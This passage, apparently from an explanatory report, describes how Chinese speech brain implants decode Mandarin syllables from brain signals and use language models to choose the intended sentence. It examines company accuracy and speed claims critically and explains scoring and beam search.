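# Large language models as decoders in Chinese brain implants for speech (2026)

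## What did Chinese brain-implant firms say they were doing in 2026?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and converts it into text, sound or commands for a device. Speech BCIs are for people who know what they want to say but cannot control the muscles needed to say it. Electrodes pick up the brain activity behind an attempt to speak, and software turns it into words. By May 2026, Chinese firms that build speech implants were saying that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, helped them convert neural signals into text or audio. They said the results were more accurate than those of earlier signal analysis and came at close to the speed of ordinary speech.

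Neuracle's NEO, the implant that China approved for sale in March 2026, is a different product that restores hand movement to people with spinal cord injuries in the neck. It does not decode speech. According to China Daily's *Policy, venture capital powering commercial rollouts* (2026), NEO decodes the brain signals produced when a patient intends to grasp something, and an air-driven glove then closes the hand.

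NeuroXess, a company in Shanghai, claimed the highest speech rate. In May it said that a patient with epilepsy had reached 300 characters a minute, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). A Chinese character nearly always stands for one syllable, so characters per minute is a natural measure of Mandarin speech. *国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* (李 and 王, 2026) reports that people usually talk at more than 150 characters a minute, so NeuroXess was claiming roughly double the ordinary rate.

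NeuroXess had earlier given this number as a forecast. Liu reported in *Shanghai startup NeuroXess takes on Musk's Neuralink with flexible cortical electrode implants* that the company thought AI-assisted models could eventually raise output to about 307 characters a minute. In December 2025 its founder, Tao Hu, made the same prediction to Xu in *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface*, giving it as roughly 300 "words" a minute, against 150 in natural speech. "Words" here almost certainly means characters, since the comparison is otherwise identical. About five months later, NeuroXess reported that it had reached the predicted speed in one person.

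It has not published that result, so outsiders cannot check how many different sentences the patient produced, whether the patient was speaking aloud, or how much of each sentence came from the language model. Any of these could change what 300 characters a minute means. In an interview for City News Service's *Scientist Turns Brain Signals Into Action as China's BCI Industry Grows* (2025), Tao had urged the field to put clinical evidence first and avoid exaggeration.

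NeuroXess had peer-reviewed data for a much smaller claim. Inside BCI reports that in the company's 2025 study in *Science Advances*, a language model raised character accuracy from 61.5% to 73.1%, at about 50 characters a minute, for one woman and a fixed set of five sentences. The woman had epilepsy, and ALS News Today's *BCI technology may give voice to Mandarin speakers with paralysis* notes that her speech was unaffected. The published data therefore supported the idea that a language model improves accuracy, but not the claim of near-normal speed, and none of it came from a person who had lost the ability to speak.

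At a Beijing forum in March 2026, a speaker said that all seven patients with Beinao-1, an implant developed in the city, had "regained movement and speech functions" (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026). The speech claim could mean anything from a handful of decoded words to conversation. The only speech figure Inside BCI gives for Beinao-1 is 52% accuracy on a limited set of words, from a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

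西湖灵犀, a start-up from Westlake University in Hangzhou, gave more exact but lower figures. *西湖大学走出的脑机接口团队 成功解码中文脑电波* (童, 2026) reports accuracy above 70% for single characters and above 50% for sentences of four to eight characters, with input at 30 characters a minute, which is much slower than speech. These are the company's own numbers, from clinical experiments at a hospital in Zhejiang.

By the end of the year, the firms differed in how they described the role of LLMs. In November, the team behind a StairMed implant announced results from a woman with ALS, using a system that included an LLM. NeuroXess made a selling point of not using one. IT之家's *全球首款：脑虎科技“三全”言语脑机接口启动GCP注册临床* (2026) reports a company figure of 94.7% accuracy at 112 characters a minute with no LLM assisting the decoding, which NeuroXess presented as an interim research result. That speed is little more than a third of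 what the company had announced in May, which suggests that the two tests differed considerably, though the company has not explained how.

### The organisations behind the speech work

NeuroXess, which Tao founded in 2021, makes thin, flexible films of electrodes that lie on the surface of the brain. According to Liu, the film has 256 recording channels at about 64 per square centimetre, so the whole array covers about four square centimetres. The company also makes an implant designed to restore hand movement. *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators chose this movement implant for fast-track review in July 2026.

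StairMed, also in Shanghai, builds wireless implants with very fine electrodes that enter the brain tissue. Zhao Zhengtuo, one of its founders, leads the Chinese Academy of Sciences team that developed electrodes of this kind. They are about a hundredth of the width of a human hair, according to Xinhua's *Chinese research team launches clinical trial for invasive brain-computer interface*. StairMed also works on implants for movement. The company told Liu and Zhang (2026, *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*) that three paralysed patients were steering computer cursors with its implants by July 2026.

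The INSIDE institute, a Shanghai research body, develops software for decoding Mandarin from brain recordings. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Breakthrough in brain-computer interface gives voice to the voiceless* (2025) calls it the Shanghai Yansi Institute of Brain-like Artificial Intelligence and credits it and Huashan Hospital with a system for decoding intended Chinese speech.

Huashan Hospital, affiliated with Fudan University, works with NeuroXess, StairMed and INSIDE, supplying the surgeons, the patients and much of the knowledge of which brain areas handle speech. Its neurosurgeons have drawn on close to 1,000 operations on tumours in the brain's language areas. Inside BCI notes that several researchers took part in both the NeuroXess study of 2025 and the StairMed trial of 2026. The Shanghai results are therefore less independent of one another than the number of companies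 suggests. Similar progress at two of these firms may partly reflect the same doctors and linguists using their methods on different devices.

### What the electrodes record

In KrASIA's *How far are brain-computer interfaces from restoring and extending human ability?*, Zhao sorts BCIs by the direction information travels. Some send signals into the nervous system, for example to treat Parkinson's disease or restore hearing, while speech implants carry information out of it. In the NeuroXess design, electrodes detect brain signals, an implanted chip handles power and wireless transmission, and algorithms outside the body interpret the signals. The central part of that software is the neural decoder, a trained network that converts the recorded signals into probabilities of speech sounds or syllables.

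How much information the decoder gets depends on where the electrodes are. The dura mater, a tough outer membrane, lies between the skull and the brain.

NEO and Beinao-1 place electrodes above the dura, where they don't touch the brain. This puts brain tissue at less risk, but the electrodes are farther from the cells and record a more blurred sum of their activity. NeuroXess uses electrocorticography (ECoG), which places electrodes under the dura, on the brain surface. ECoG also records the combined activity of many cells, but in finer detail. ECoG decoders rely heavily on high-gamma activity, which is fast electrical activity that closely follows local brain activity. Tao's team uses the band from 70 to 150 cycles a second, according to Shanghai's science and technology commission, STCSM (2025).

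StairMed's electrodes go into the brain tissue and can record single neurons. This requires a more invasive operation, and over time the body forms scar tissue around implanted electrodes, which can weaken the signal. Flexible electrodes are meant to limit this damage.

Researchers also use stereo-electroencephalography (sEEG), in which surgeons insert thin depth electrodes, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures. *Du-IN* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes sEEG as less damaging than ECoG and underexplored in speech research.

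Many of the people tested could talk perfectly well. They were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in or on the brain for medical reasons, and they could spend some of their days in hospital reading syllables aloud for the researchers. This is a practical way to collect data because the researchers know exactly what each person said and when. It doesn't show how well the same decoder would work for someone who makes no intelligible sound.

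There is good reason to expect it to work. Speaking requires fast, coordinated movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The motor cortex issues the commands, and nerve cells in the brainstem relay them to the muscles. ALS kills cells along this route and a brainstem stroke can cut it, but the areas upstream may keep producing commands that never reach the muscles. *Towards an End-to-End Framework for Invasive Brain Signal Decoding* (2024) states that people who need speech implants typically still have intact language centres. Electrodes can pick up the motor commands during attempted speech, which means trying to speak whether or not any intelligible sound comes out.

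This does not hold for everyone who has lost speech. ALS also damages some cells in the motor cortex, and a stroke that destroys the language areas may leave no clear command to record. NeuroXess says its speech implant is for people who cannot speak normally because of dysarthria, which is impaired control of the speech muscles, and that it uses signals produced while they actively try to talk. This is much narrower than the "reading thoughts" described in headlines.

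### Mandarin syllables and the job of a language model

A Mandarin syllable has an initial (the opening consonant), a final (the rest of the sound) and a tone (the pitch pattern). In *tāng*, "soup", the initial is *t*, the final is *ang*, and the tone is high and level. The same syllable with a rising tone is *táng*, "sugar"; with a low, dipping tone it is *tǎng*, "to lie down"; and with a falling tone it is *tàng*, "scalding hot". A wrong tone could therefore change what a patient tells a carer.

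Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, marks tone with an accent. Without the accent, a syllable such as *tang* may stand for dozens of characters. Mandarin has only about 400 of these toneless syllables. 西湖灵犀 built its system around 407 core syllables, and The Debrief's *China Advances in BCI Race with 50+ Human Implants* gives a count of 418 for NeuroXess. The set is small enough for the neural decoder to learn each syllable as a separate item, but it is then difficult to work out which character each syllable stands for.

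Decoding the tone correctly narrows the possible words but can still leave many. Falling-tone *shì* can be 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") or 市 ("city"), among many others. Listeners unconsciously use context to tell which word is meant, and a language model can use context to choose the word for a decoder.

A language model scores how likely a sequence of words or characters is. An LLM is a language model with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. After 我要喝 ("I want to drink"), it will give 汤 ("soup") a high probability and 糖 ("sugar") a low one. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the sentence's score. If the decoder has produced *wo yao he tang* with no reliable tones, the model will score 我要喝汤 ("I want to drink soup") higher than 我要喝糖 ("I want to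 drink sugar").

The language model gets information about the patient's intention only from the decoder. It ranks "soup" higher because people write about drinking soup more often, and would rank it just as high if the patient had meant something unusual.

Researchers usually compare systems that produce Chinese text by their character error rate (CER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the correct sentence.

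CER = (wrong + missing + added) ÷ characters in the correct sentence

Suppose a patient means 我想喝热水 ("I want to drink hot water"), which has five characters, and the screen shows 我想和水. The system has replaced 喝 ("drink") with 和 ("and") and dropped 热 ("hot"). Those two errors give a CER of 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors, but the total is divided by the length of the correct sentence. If the patient means 喝水 ("drink water") and the screen shows 和谁一起 ("together with whom"), two characters are wrong and two are extra, so the CER is 4 ÷ 2, or 200%.

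Company announcements tend to give an "accuracy" instead. If that means 100% minus the CER, NeuroXess's 94.7% would be about one error in every nineteen characters. But a firm can also compute accuracy over syllables, or ignore wrongly added characters, and press reports seldom specify the method. The test matters at least as much. Getting 90% right is far harder when the patient may say anything than when the system only has to recognise one of five known sentences.

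### Three things that reports call a "large model"

Chinese press reports use the term 大模型 ("large model") for at least three different pieces of software. Only one uses knowledge of written Chinese to work out which sentence the patient meant.

This report is mainly about the language model that chooses a sentence to fit the decoded syllables. NeuroXess says its speech system uses one model to detect when the patient starts trying to speak, another to decode syllables and tones, and then a language model that uses context to screen the candidates and correct errors. The system that Huashan tested with StairMed's implant is divided similarly, and uses a Chinese-made LLM, which the team did not name, to resolve ambiguous words. A much smaller language model, built by counting which characters tend to follow which, can also rank candidate sentences, so a report that "a language model" improved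 the output does not establish that an LLM did it.

In NeuroXess's demonstration of late 2024, the patient's decoded sentences drove a digital avatar and a live conversation with a large AI model. The model received finished text after decoding, as it would from a keyboard, so its fluent replies are no evidence that the decoding was accurate.

NeuroXess took this use further in September 2026 with a man paralysed below the shoulders by a spinal injury. He used his implant to sketch a favourite game character and enter prompts. An AI model generated several designs, he picked one, and a 3D printer made the figure. According to 上海证券报's *脑机接口临床新进展* (2026), the company says the model interprets and expands the user's input and offers options. The man used the implant to control digital devices, but a reader who sees "brain implant" and "large model" in the same story could easily mistake this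 for a speech result.

People also use the term loosely for a large network trained on brain signals. The training can resemble that of a language model. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained their model, Du-IN, to fill in hidden parts of sEEG recordings, much as some language models learn by filling in hidden words. The recordings came from 12 people reading Chinese words, and the researchers tested the finished network by having it identify which of 61 words a person had read. A network like this may decode brain signals very well, but it has learned patterns in brain activity rather than written Chinese, so it cannot judge whether a sentence makes sense.

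*Towards an End-to-End Framework for Invasive Brain Signal Decoding* describes LLMs trained further to process brain activity directly, with no separate step in which a decoder first identifies particular sounds. In such a system it is difficult to tell which part of a sentence came from the brain and which from the model's knowledge of text. The systems that NeuroXess, 西湖灵犀 and the StairMed team described in 2026 keep the neural decoder and the language model separate, so at least in principle an engineer can switch the language model off and see what the decoder produces by itself.

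## How does an implant turn speech signals into probable syllables?

For each syllable a person speaks, a neural decoder lists possible syllables and assigns each a probability. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published account of how a Chinese system does this. NeuroXess, Huashan Hospital and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences jointly conducted this study, which appeared in *Science Advances*.

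The study's only participant was a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons at Huashan laid a flexible sheet of 256 electrodes on the surface of her brain to find where her seizures began. They took it out after 13 days and removed the tissue causing the seizures. The electrodes were 3 millimetres apart, so the sheet covered roughly 23 square centimetres. Its grid was much coarser than that of NeuroXess's film, which has the same number of channels in four square centimetres.

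The sheet lay mainly over the lower part of the sensorimotor cortex, which controls the face, mouth and throat and receives sensation from them, and over nearby areas involved in hearing and language. Before the operation, the team scanned the woman's brain while she opened her jaw, curled her tongue, pushed out her lips and voiced the sound *yi*. The electrodes that later contributed most to decoding lay mostly over the areas active during these scans. So the decoder relied much more on signals that control mouth movements than on signals related to the meaning of words.

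### From voltage to high-gamma activity

Each electrode measured a tiny voltage 15,000 times a second. Much of the variation in that voltage had nothing to do with speech, so the software first removed as much of it as possible. It dropped faulty channels, then subtracted the average voltage of all the electrodes from each electrode's voltage, which cancels noise that reaches the whole sheet at once. A filter then removed interference from mains electricity at 50 cycles a second and its multiples. The multiples matter because 100 and 150 fall inside the high-gamma range.

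A second filter kept only the high-gamma activity, here between 70 and 170 cycles a second. The decoder needs only the size of this oscillation, so the software traced a smooth curve along the peaks of the waves. It then averaged the curve over overlapping 50-millisecond windows, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, which gave 100 values a second from each electrode.

Some electrodes naturally give larger values than others. To make them comparable, the software expressed each value as a distance from that electrode's usual level:

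standardised value = (value − usual average) ÷ usual spread

The "spread" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values normally vary. If an electrode usually reads 10 with a spread of 2, a reading of 16 becomes 3, which is far above normal. The researchers used fixed averages and spreads from earlier days, because a live system can't wait until the end of a session to calculate them. For the same reason, the live filters used only data that had already arrived. Filters applied to a stored recording can also use later data, which is one reason good results on recordings may not carry over to live use.

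### From a one-second window to a list of probabilities

The software next has to find where a syllable starts and cut out one second of data, from 300 milliseconds before the onset to 700 milliseconds after it. The data from before the onset is useful because the brain begins to direct the mouth before any sound comes out. The network takes in 250 values at each of 100 time steps, so one spoken syllable becomes about 25,000 numbers.

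The researchers tried three kinds of neural network on these windows, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) performed best. An LSTM goes through a recording step by step and carries forward a summary of what came before. This suits speech, where the order of the movements helps distinguish one syllable from another. This LSTM ran through each window both forwards and backwards, so it could not start until the whole second of data had arrived.

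To train the network, the researchers needed many examples of each syllable. They cut a list of 418 toneless syllables to 394, mostly by removing rare ones that the woman did not know. For each syllable, she read a character aloud from a screen three times in a row. She read 130 of the syllables about 60 times each and the other 264 about 30 times each, for a total of more than 15,000 readings. This took around nine hours over nine days. During training, an algorithm compared the network's output with the syllable she had spoken and adjusted the network's parameters to make the correct syllable more probable.

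A second network of similar design received the same window but identified only the tone. The first network chose among 394 toneless syllables and the second among four tones, and the system then combined the two sets of probabilities. The paper describes its decoding unit as the tonal syllable, but neither network chose directly among Mandarin's roughly 1,300 tonal syllables.

Suppose the woman says 汤 (*tāng*, "soup"). To use invented numbers, the syllable network might give *tang* 60% and *dang* 25%, while the tone network gives the high, level tone 70% and the rising tone 20%. Multiplying these gives 42% for *tāng*, about 18% for *dāng* and 12% for *táng*, "sugar". The correct syllable is the most probable, but later stages of the system can still use the others.

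A dictionary then converted each syllable and tone into candidate characters, and a language model helped choose among them. Qian and colleagues used a 3-gram model, a simple counting model that considers only the previous two characters. 李 and 王 compare it to the software that suggests characters on a phone. The counts came from the sentences used in the experiment, so the model had already processed the sentences the team tested it on. The only LLM in the study was the chatbot that received her finished text.

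### What the 71.2% and the 50 characters a minute measured

The syllable network's first choice was right 71.2% of the time, without help from a language model. Random guessing among 394 syllables would be right about 0.25% of the time, so the recordings contained a lot of information about what she was saying. In most of its mistakes, the network confused syllables that sound alike.

The number of examples mattered far more than the number of syllables. Accuracy rose from 20.4% with five readings of each syllable to 55.6% with 20, while increasing the set from 50 syllables to 350 lowered it only slightly. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reported an earlier company announcement that a NeuroXess patient had reached 71% accuracy with 142 syllables after five days. This was almost certainly the same woman partway through her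 training, and her accuracy also held steady as the set nearly tripled.

The 71.2% figure may be slightly too high. The researchers divided the readings into training and test sets at random. Because she had read every character three times in a row, most test readings would have had another reading of the same character in the training set, recorded seconds earlier or later. Brain recordings made seconds apart resemble each other for reasons unrelated to speech, and a network can use that resemblance.

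The tone result, 69.1% against 25% for guessing, needs more caution. The team chose one character to stand for each syllable, so in the character-reading task she normally said a given syllable in only one tone. A network that recognised the syllable could therefore get the tone right without detecting pitch. Testing it on familiar syllables in unfamiliar tones would show how much it had learned about tone. The researchers had expected to find more tone-related activity, and suggest that the sheet did not fully cover the area that controls the larynx, where pitch is produced.

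Even at 71.2% accuracy per syllable, errors add up over a sentence. If the errors are independent, all seven syllables of a short sentence will be right only about 9% of the time. At 85% accuracy per syllable, that rises to 32%. The woman's results show the same effect over shorter stretches. When she spoke commands of one to three characters to a robotic hand, the system got 78.3% of the characters right but only 54.0% of the complete commands.

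The language model raised character accuracy from 61.5% to 73.1% in a small live test. On the last day of recording, the woman read the same five sentences six times, pausing between characters. Both percentages and the limits of their confidence intervals are multiples of 1/26, so the five sentences probably contained 26 characters in total. If so, the language model increased the number of correct characters by about three.

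Pandaily's *Mandarin Chinese Decoded from Brain Signals* (2025) and People's Daily (2026) report that the system needed 65 milliseconds to decode a syllable, a figure that does not appear in the main text of the paper. This is probably the computing time after the data window is complete. The full delay between starting a syllable and seeing it on the screen must be longer, because the network needs the 700 milliseconds of data that follow the onset.

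Qian and colleagues report a speed of 49.7 characters a minute with the language model and 56.7 without it, though press accounts give the first number as 49.6. They calculated these rates from the system's delays rather than by counting the characters that appeared in a minute. A rate of 56.7 means one character every 1.06 seconds, which matches a one-second window plus about 60 milliseconds of computing. A rate of 49.7 means one every 1.21 seconds, so the language model added about 150 milliseconds per character.

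The woman averaged about 30 characters a minute in the character-reading task and read the test sentences at a similar pace, so the system could not have been transcribing her at the published speed of 50 characters a minute. That figure is better understood as an estimate of how fast the software could run if it received each new syllable as soon as it finished processing the last.

### Why it matters that she could speak

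The woman could speak normally, and she read everything aloud. 李 and 王 say she tried to read the characters in her head, which makes the experiment sound closer to silent communication than it was.

During training, speech-recognition software checked her pronunciation and turned each character green when she got it right. The researchers later used the audio to adjust the onset times and correct the labels wherever she had said something other than the character on the screen. For someone who makes no intelligible sound, however, researchers can only assume that the person attempted the right syllable at roughly the right moment.

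In the live test, the team was short of time, so it used a microphone to detect when she began each syllable and decoded only which syllable it was from her brain signals. A completely silent patient could not have used that version.

A paralysed person's brain signals may also differ. Most of the one-second window falls after speech begins, when the woman could hear her voice and feel her mouth moving. The researchers think the activity they saw in her temporal lobe may partly reflect her listening to herself. A paralysed person who tries to speak gets little or none of this feedback, so a decoder that depended on it would perform worse.

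Qian and colleagues later built an onset detector that needs no microphone. It registers speech once the neural signal has indicated it for 140 milliseconds in a row, and its total delay is 210 milliseconds. They tested it on this woman's data and on a second epilepsy patient, and report that it also worked for silent speech. This is encouraging, but detecting the start of silent speech is much easier than identifying which of 394 syllables the person means. People's Daily reports that the team next plans to attempt silent decoding in real time, using a wireless implant that can stay in place for longer.

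English-language systems have turned the attempted speech of people with ALS and brainstem stroke into text, so decoding can work in paralysed people. But the 71.2% figure depended on nine hours of carefully labelled, audible speech, which paralysed people cannot supply.

### Building syllables from their parts

Nine hours of reading would exhaust many of these patients. In July 2025, the INSIDE institute and Huashan reported a much quicker method. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, ten epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes read 54 characters aloud during 100 minutes of training, and the system could then decode 1,951 common characters.

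It did this by decoding the initial and the final of each syllable separately. If a patient has read only 他 (*tā*, "he") and 忙 (*máng*, "busy"), one classifier has examples of the initials *t* and *m*, and another has examples of the finals *a* and *ang*. When the patient then says *tang*, the first classifier can identify *t* and the second *ang*, although the patient never read that syllable in training. The system can also assemble *ma*, so two characters cover four syllables, and the advantage grows quickly with the number of parts. *BrainStratify* (2025), a study of decoding methods for brain implants, covers Mandarin with 49 output classes, including one for silence and one for a technical blank, while the whole-syllable network needed 394.

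Homophones account for much of the rest, because once a system can recognise *tang*, every character with that pronunciation counts as decodable. Mandarin has about 3,500 common characters, roughly nine for each syllable if tone is ignored. At that average, 54 syllables would cover fewer than 500 characters, so homophones alone would probably not bring the total to 1,951. The system must also have been recombining initials and finals.

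The number 1,951 describes what the system can output and gives little information about how often that output is right. China Daily's *Breakthrough in Shanghai lab gives voice to thought* (2025) states that the system interpreted these words correctly and produced sentences in under half a second, but gives no error rate for characters outside the training set. The announced accuracies were over 83% for initials and over 84% for finals. A syllable is right only if both parts are, which would happen about 70% of the time if the errors were independent. It is unclear from the announcements whether these accuracies were averages or the best patient's results.

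*Towards unified brain-to-text decoding across speech production and perception* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a full scientific account. One of its senior authors is Li Meng, INSIDE's chief scientist, and several others work at Huashan. The details do not exactly match the announcement. The study had 12 participants, ten of whom trained on 49 characters, and most sessions lasted two to three hours. The paper may describe a later version of the system or a separate experiment, but the method is the same.

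Yuan and colleagues' 2026 study uses separate models to process brain signals and write sentences. A convolutional network processes the signals by detecting small local patterns across electrodes and time. *NeuroSketch* (2025) describes its design. The network's candidate syllables then go to an LLM, which never processes the brain signals themselves. This LLM is a version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, which the team trained further to turn toneless syllables into sentences. The Shanghai announcement describes a large language model that reads brain signals. If the 2025 system had the same structure as the 2026 one, the announcement wrongly attributed the signal processing to the LLM.

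When patients spoke, the decoder identified an average of 59.5% of initials and 50.2% of finals, considerably lower than the figures announced in 2025. The best individual results, 85.1% and 80.2%, were much closer to those figures. The test was demanding because the decoder had trained only on single characters but had to decode sentences. The researchers also checked whether the sound of the patients' voices had leaked into the electrical recordings and found no evidence of this. Such leakage would have made decoding look easier than it was.

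### Whole syllables or parts?

No published study has yet compared the two units by decoding the same recordings with each. The existing studies show the drawbacks of each unit, but they differ in their electrodes, patients and tests, so the gap between their accuracy figures cannot be attributed to the choice of unit.

Decoding whole syllables takes more training time than decoding initials and finals, because every syllable needs its own examples. The system also can never output a syllable that was missing from training. Even 20 readings of each of the 394 syllables, which gave only 55.6% accuracy, would have taken the NeuroXess participant more than four hours. When a system decodes initials and finals separately, each reading provides an example of both, and either can be reused in many other syllables. Yuan and colleagues somewhat overstate this advantage. They describe the NeuroXess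 study as 13 days of recording at two to three hours a day, which would be at least 26 hours. Qian and colleagues report about nine hours in total, which agrees with the number of readings and the participant's reading speed.

Reusing parts works well only if a part produces similar brain activity in every syllable where it occurs. Yuan and colleagues tested this with two participants, who trained on 60 toneless syllables and then spoke and heard sentences containing 17 new ones. Accuracy for initials was 71.4% in the new syllables, about 5 percentage points lower than in familiar ones. For finals, it was 40.6%, about 15 points lower. If errors in the two parts are independent, the system would get both parts right about 29% of the time for a new syllable, compared with about 42% for a familiar one.

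The likely reason is that the mouth does not make a final the same way every time. The *i* in *shi* is pronounced with the tongue curled back, while the *i* in *ji* is a high vowel made at the front of the mouth. Pinyin spells them identically, so the classifier has to treat two different movements as one category. The NeuroXess team makes a related argument in People's Daily for decoding whole syllables directly, saying that they last longer, have more stable patterns in the brain, and do not have to be reassembled from pieces.

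Qian and colleagues add that Mandarin syllables are so short that getting one sound wrong often produces another real syllable. If the decoder mistakes *t* for *d*, *tang* becomes *dang*, and the syllable alone doesn't reveal the error. In a longer English word, the remaining sounds usually would. This is a good argument against choosing each sound too early, but it is weaker against a system that keeps several candidates. If *t* and *d* are nearly tied, such a system can pass both *tang* and *dang* to the next stage. The whole-syllable network also confuses similar-sounding syllables.

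The practical differences between the two approaches could shrink. *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* describes a system for depth electrodes that predicts initials, finals and tones separately, using information about how Mandarin syllables sound. Its best participant reached a median character accuracy of 71% on stored recordings, over the full range of characters. Such information could help a system tell apart the different versions of a final, and Yuan and colleagues propose trying something similar. To shorten training, Qian and colleagues suggest building a shared model from many people's recordings and adjusting it to each new patient, which could make decoding whole syllables more practical.

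Either kind of system also has to deal with tone, which can change a word's meaning. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that a decoder's units must preserve such distinctions. An earlier study with five participants, *A brain-to-text framework for decoding natural tonal sentences*, reported 93% tone accuracy, though with only ten sentences made up of 40 different characters. Yuan and colleagues averaged 58% when their participants spoke, and found that adding such unreliable tones made the candidate syllables worse. They left tone out, so their LLM has to tell "soup" from "sugar" by context alone.

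## How does a language model choose the sentence?

The language model has to turn a neural decoder's output into a Chinese sentence. Some of the syllables in that output are wrong, and even a correct toneless syllable can stand for dozens of characters. The model has to deal with both problems at once because nothing marks which syllables are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate their 2026 method with the syllables *fang jian hen nuan huo*, which stand for 房间很暖和 ("The room is warm"). On its own, *fang* could be 房 ("house"), 方 ("square"), 放 ("to put") or 访 ("to visit"), among others. Mandarin has eight or nine common characters per toneless syllable on average, so five syllables can represent roughly 40,000 strings of characters. Knowing the tones would reduce this to about 140, based on Qian and colleagues' count of 1,298 tonal syllables. Some syllables are much more ambiguous than average,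 such as *jiā*, which has more than 20 characters even when the tone is known.

English decoders have less trouble with this because a sequence of English sounds usually fits one word or a few. In Mandarin, whole words can be ambiguous too. *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* gives the example of *qiányán*, which can mean "frontier" (前沿) or "preface" (前言) even when the decoder gets both tones right.

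### Combining brain signals with knowledge of Chinese

Speech BCIs commonly give each candidate sentence a score that adds a contribution from the neural decoder to one from the language model:

score = log P(syllables | neural signal) + α × log P(sentence)

P(syllables | neural signal) is the probability that the neural decoder assigns to the whole sequence of syllables, given the recorded brain activity. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual syllables. P(sentence) is the probability that the language model assigns to the characters, regardless of the brain activity. The weight α (alpha) sets how much the language model counts. Multiplying many small probabilities gives numbers too small to handle easily, so the software adds their logarithms instead. These logarithms are negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero.

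Suppose a patient means "The room is warm", but the decoder slightly favours *tian jian hen nu huo*, one of the wrong candidates in Yuan and colleagues' illustration. The best characters for those syllables might be 田间很怒火, roughly "in the fields very fury", which is nonsense. To use invented numbers, the decoder gives the wrong syllables a probability of 2.7% and the right ones 2.2%. The language model gives the nonsense a probability of one in 100 trillion and "The room is warm" one in a billion. With logarithms to base 10 and α set to 0.5, the scores are:

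田间很怒火: −1.57 + 0.5 × (−14) = −8.57

房间很暖和: −1.66 + 0.5 × (−9) = −6.16

The system chooses the correct sentence, although the decoder ranked its syllables lower. It would choose the nonsense sentence only if the decoder rated the wrong syllables about 300 times as probable as the right ones. The same calculation can also lead the system to replace an unusual sentence that the patient meant with a more common one.

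The rule is a practical version of Bayes' theorem, according to which the probability of a sentence given the brain signal is proportional to the probability of the signal given the sentence, multiplied by the probability of the sentence. A neural decoder instead estimates the probability of the syllables given the signal. This is proportional to the probability of the signal given the syllables if every syllable is equally common in the training data, which is often untrue. Decoders can also be overconfident. Researchers therefore try different values of α on recordings of known sentences and keep the one that gives the fewest errors.

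*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* applies the rule to English letters. A man who had lost his speech after a brainstem stroke spelled out sentences by silently trying to say a code word for each letter. The researchers assumed that their language model was too strong, so they reduced its weight. They also added a bonus for each word, because every extra word lowers P(sentence) and the rule would otherwise favour short sentences. A bonus is less necessary in the Mandarin systems described here because all the candidates for a sentence have the same number of syllables.

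The neural and LLM terms are on different scales, so their weights don't measure how much each source contributes to a sentence. For the English-language decoder *LightBeam*, Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026) multiply the neural term by 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the dataset, and the LLM's term by 1.2. The neural term adds up logarithms for ten or more time steps a second, while the LLM's term grows only as words are added.

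### Keeping several candidates with beam search

Giving the language model only the decoder's first choice for each syllable, and leaving it to find the characters, would rarely work. Suppose the decoder gets 80% of initials and 80% of finals right, which is close to the best individual results in Yuan and colleagues' study. If the errors are independent, it gets both parts of a syllable right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and all seven syllables of a short sentence right about 4% of the time (0.64⁷). In the other 96% of sentences, the language model would receive at least one wrong syllable and no alternatives to it.

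The right syllable often ranks just below the top candidate, so it helps to keep several candidates. But 416 toneless syllables can form about 12 trillion five-syllable sequences, which is too many to score. Beam search avoids this by building sequences one syllable at a time and keeping only the most probable ones at each step.

These invented probabilities show how this works for "The room is warm". For the first syllable, the decoder gives the initial *f* 50% and *t* 40%, and the final *ian* 55% and *ang* 40%. The most likely combination is *fian*, at 27.5%, but Mandarin has no such syllable, so the search discards it. That leaves *tian* at 22%, *fang* at 20% and *tang* at 16%.

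For the next two syllables, the decoder gives *jian* 60% and *hen* 70%, well ahead of any alternative. The fourth syllable is nearly a tie, with *nu* at 45% and *nuan* at 40%, and for the fifth the decoder gives *huo* 65%. Multiplying along each path gives these four leading sequences:

| Sequence | After four syllables | After adding *huo* |
|---|---|---|
| *tian jian hen nu* | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| *fang jian hen nu* | 3.8% | 2.5% |
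| *tian jian hen nuan* | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| *fang jian hen nuan* | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The correct sequence ranks fourth. If the search kept only three sequences at each step, it would discard the correct one at the fourth syllable and could not recover it later. A wider beam, which keeps more sequences, is less likely to make this mistake but takes more computing.

Yuan and colleagues keep up to 100 partial sequences and extend each with up to 50 of the most probable syllables, so they check at most 5,000 extensions per syllable instead of trillions of complete sequences. At the end, the search passes on the 20 best sequences, ranked by the neural term alone because the LLM is used only afterwards.

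The search also uses a word list, arranged as a tree where words that begin with the same syllables share a branch. After *fang*, the search can continue only with syllables that complete a listed word or start a new one. This removes many impossible sequences, but the researchers built the list from the study's own material. The training material consisted of single characters, so the longer words almost certainly came from the test sentences. In free conversation a patient could use any word, so the search would have far more candidates.

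### Dictionaries and Pinyin keyboards

Most people who type Chinese on a phone or computer already use software that turns syllables into characters. They type the syllables without tones, such as *fangjianhennuanhuo*, and the software looks up possible words in a dictionary and ranks them with a language model.

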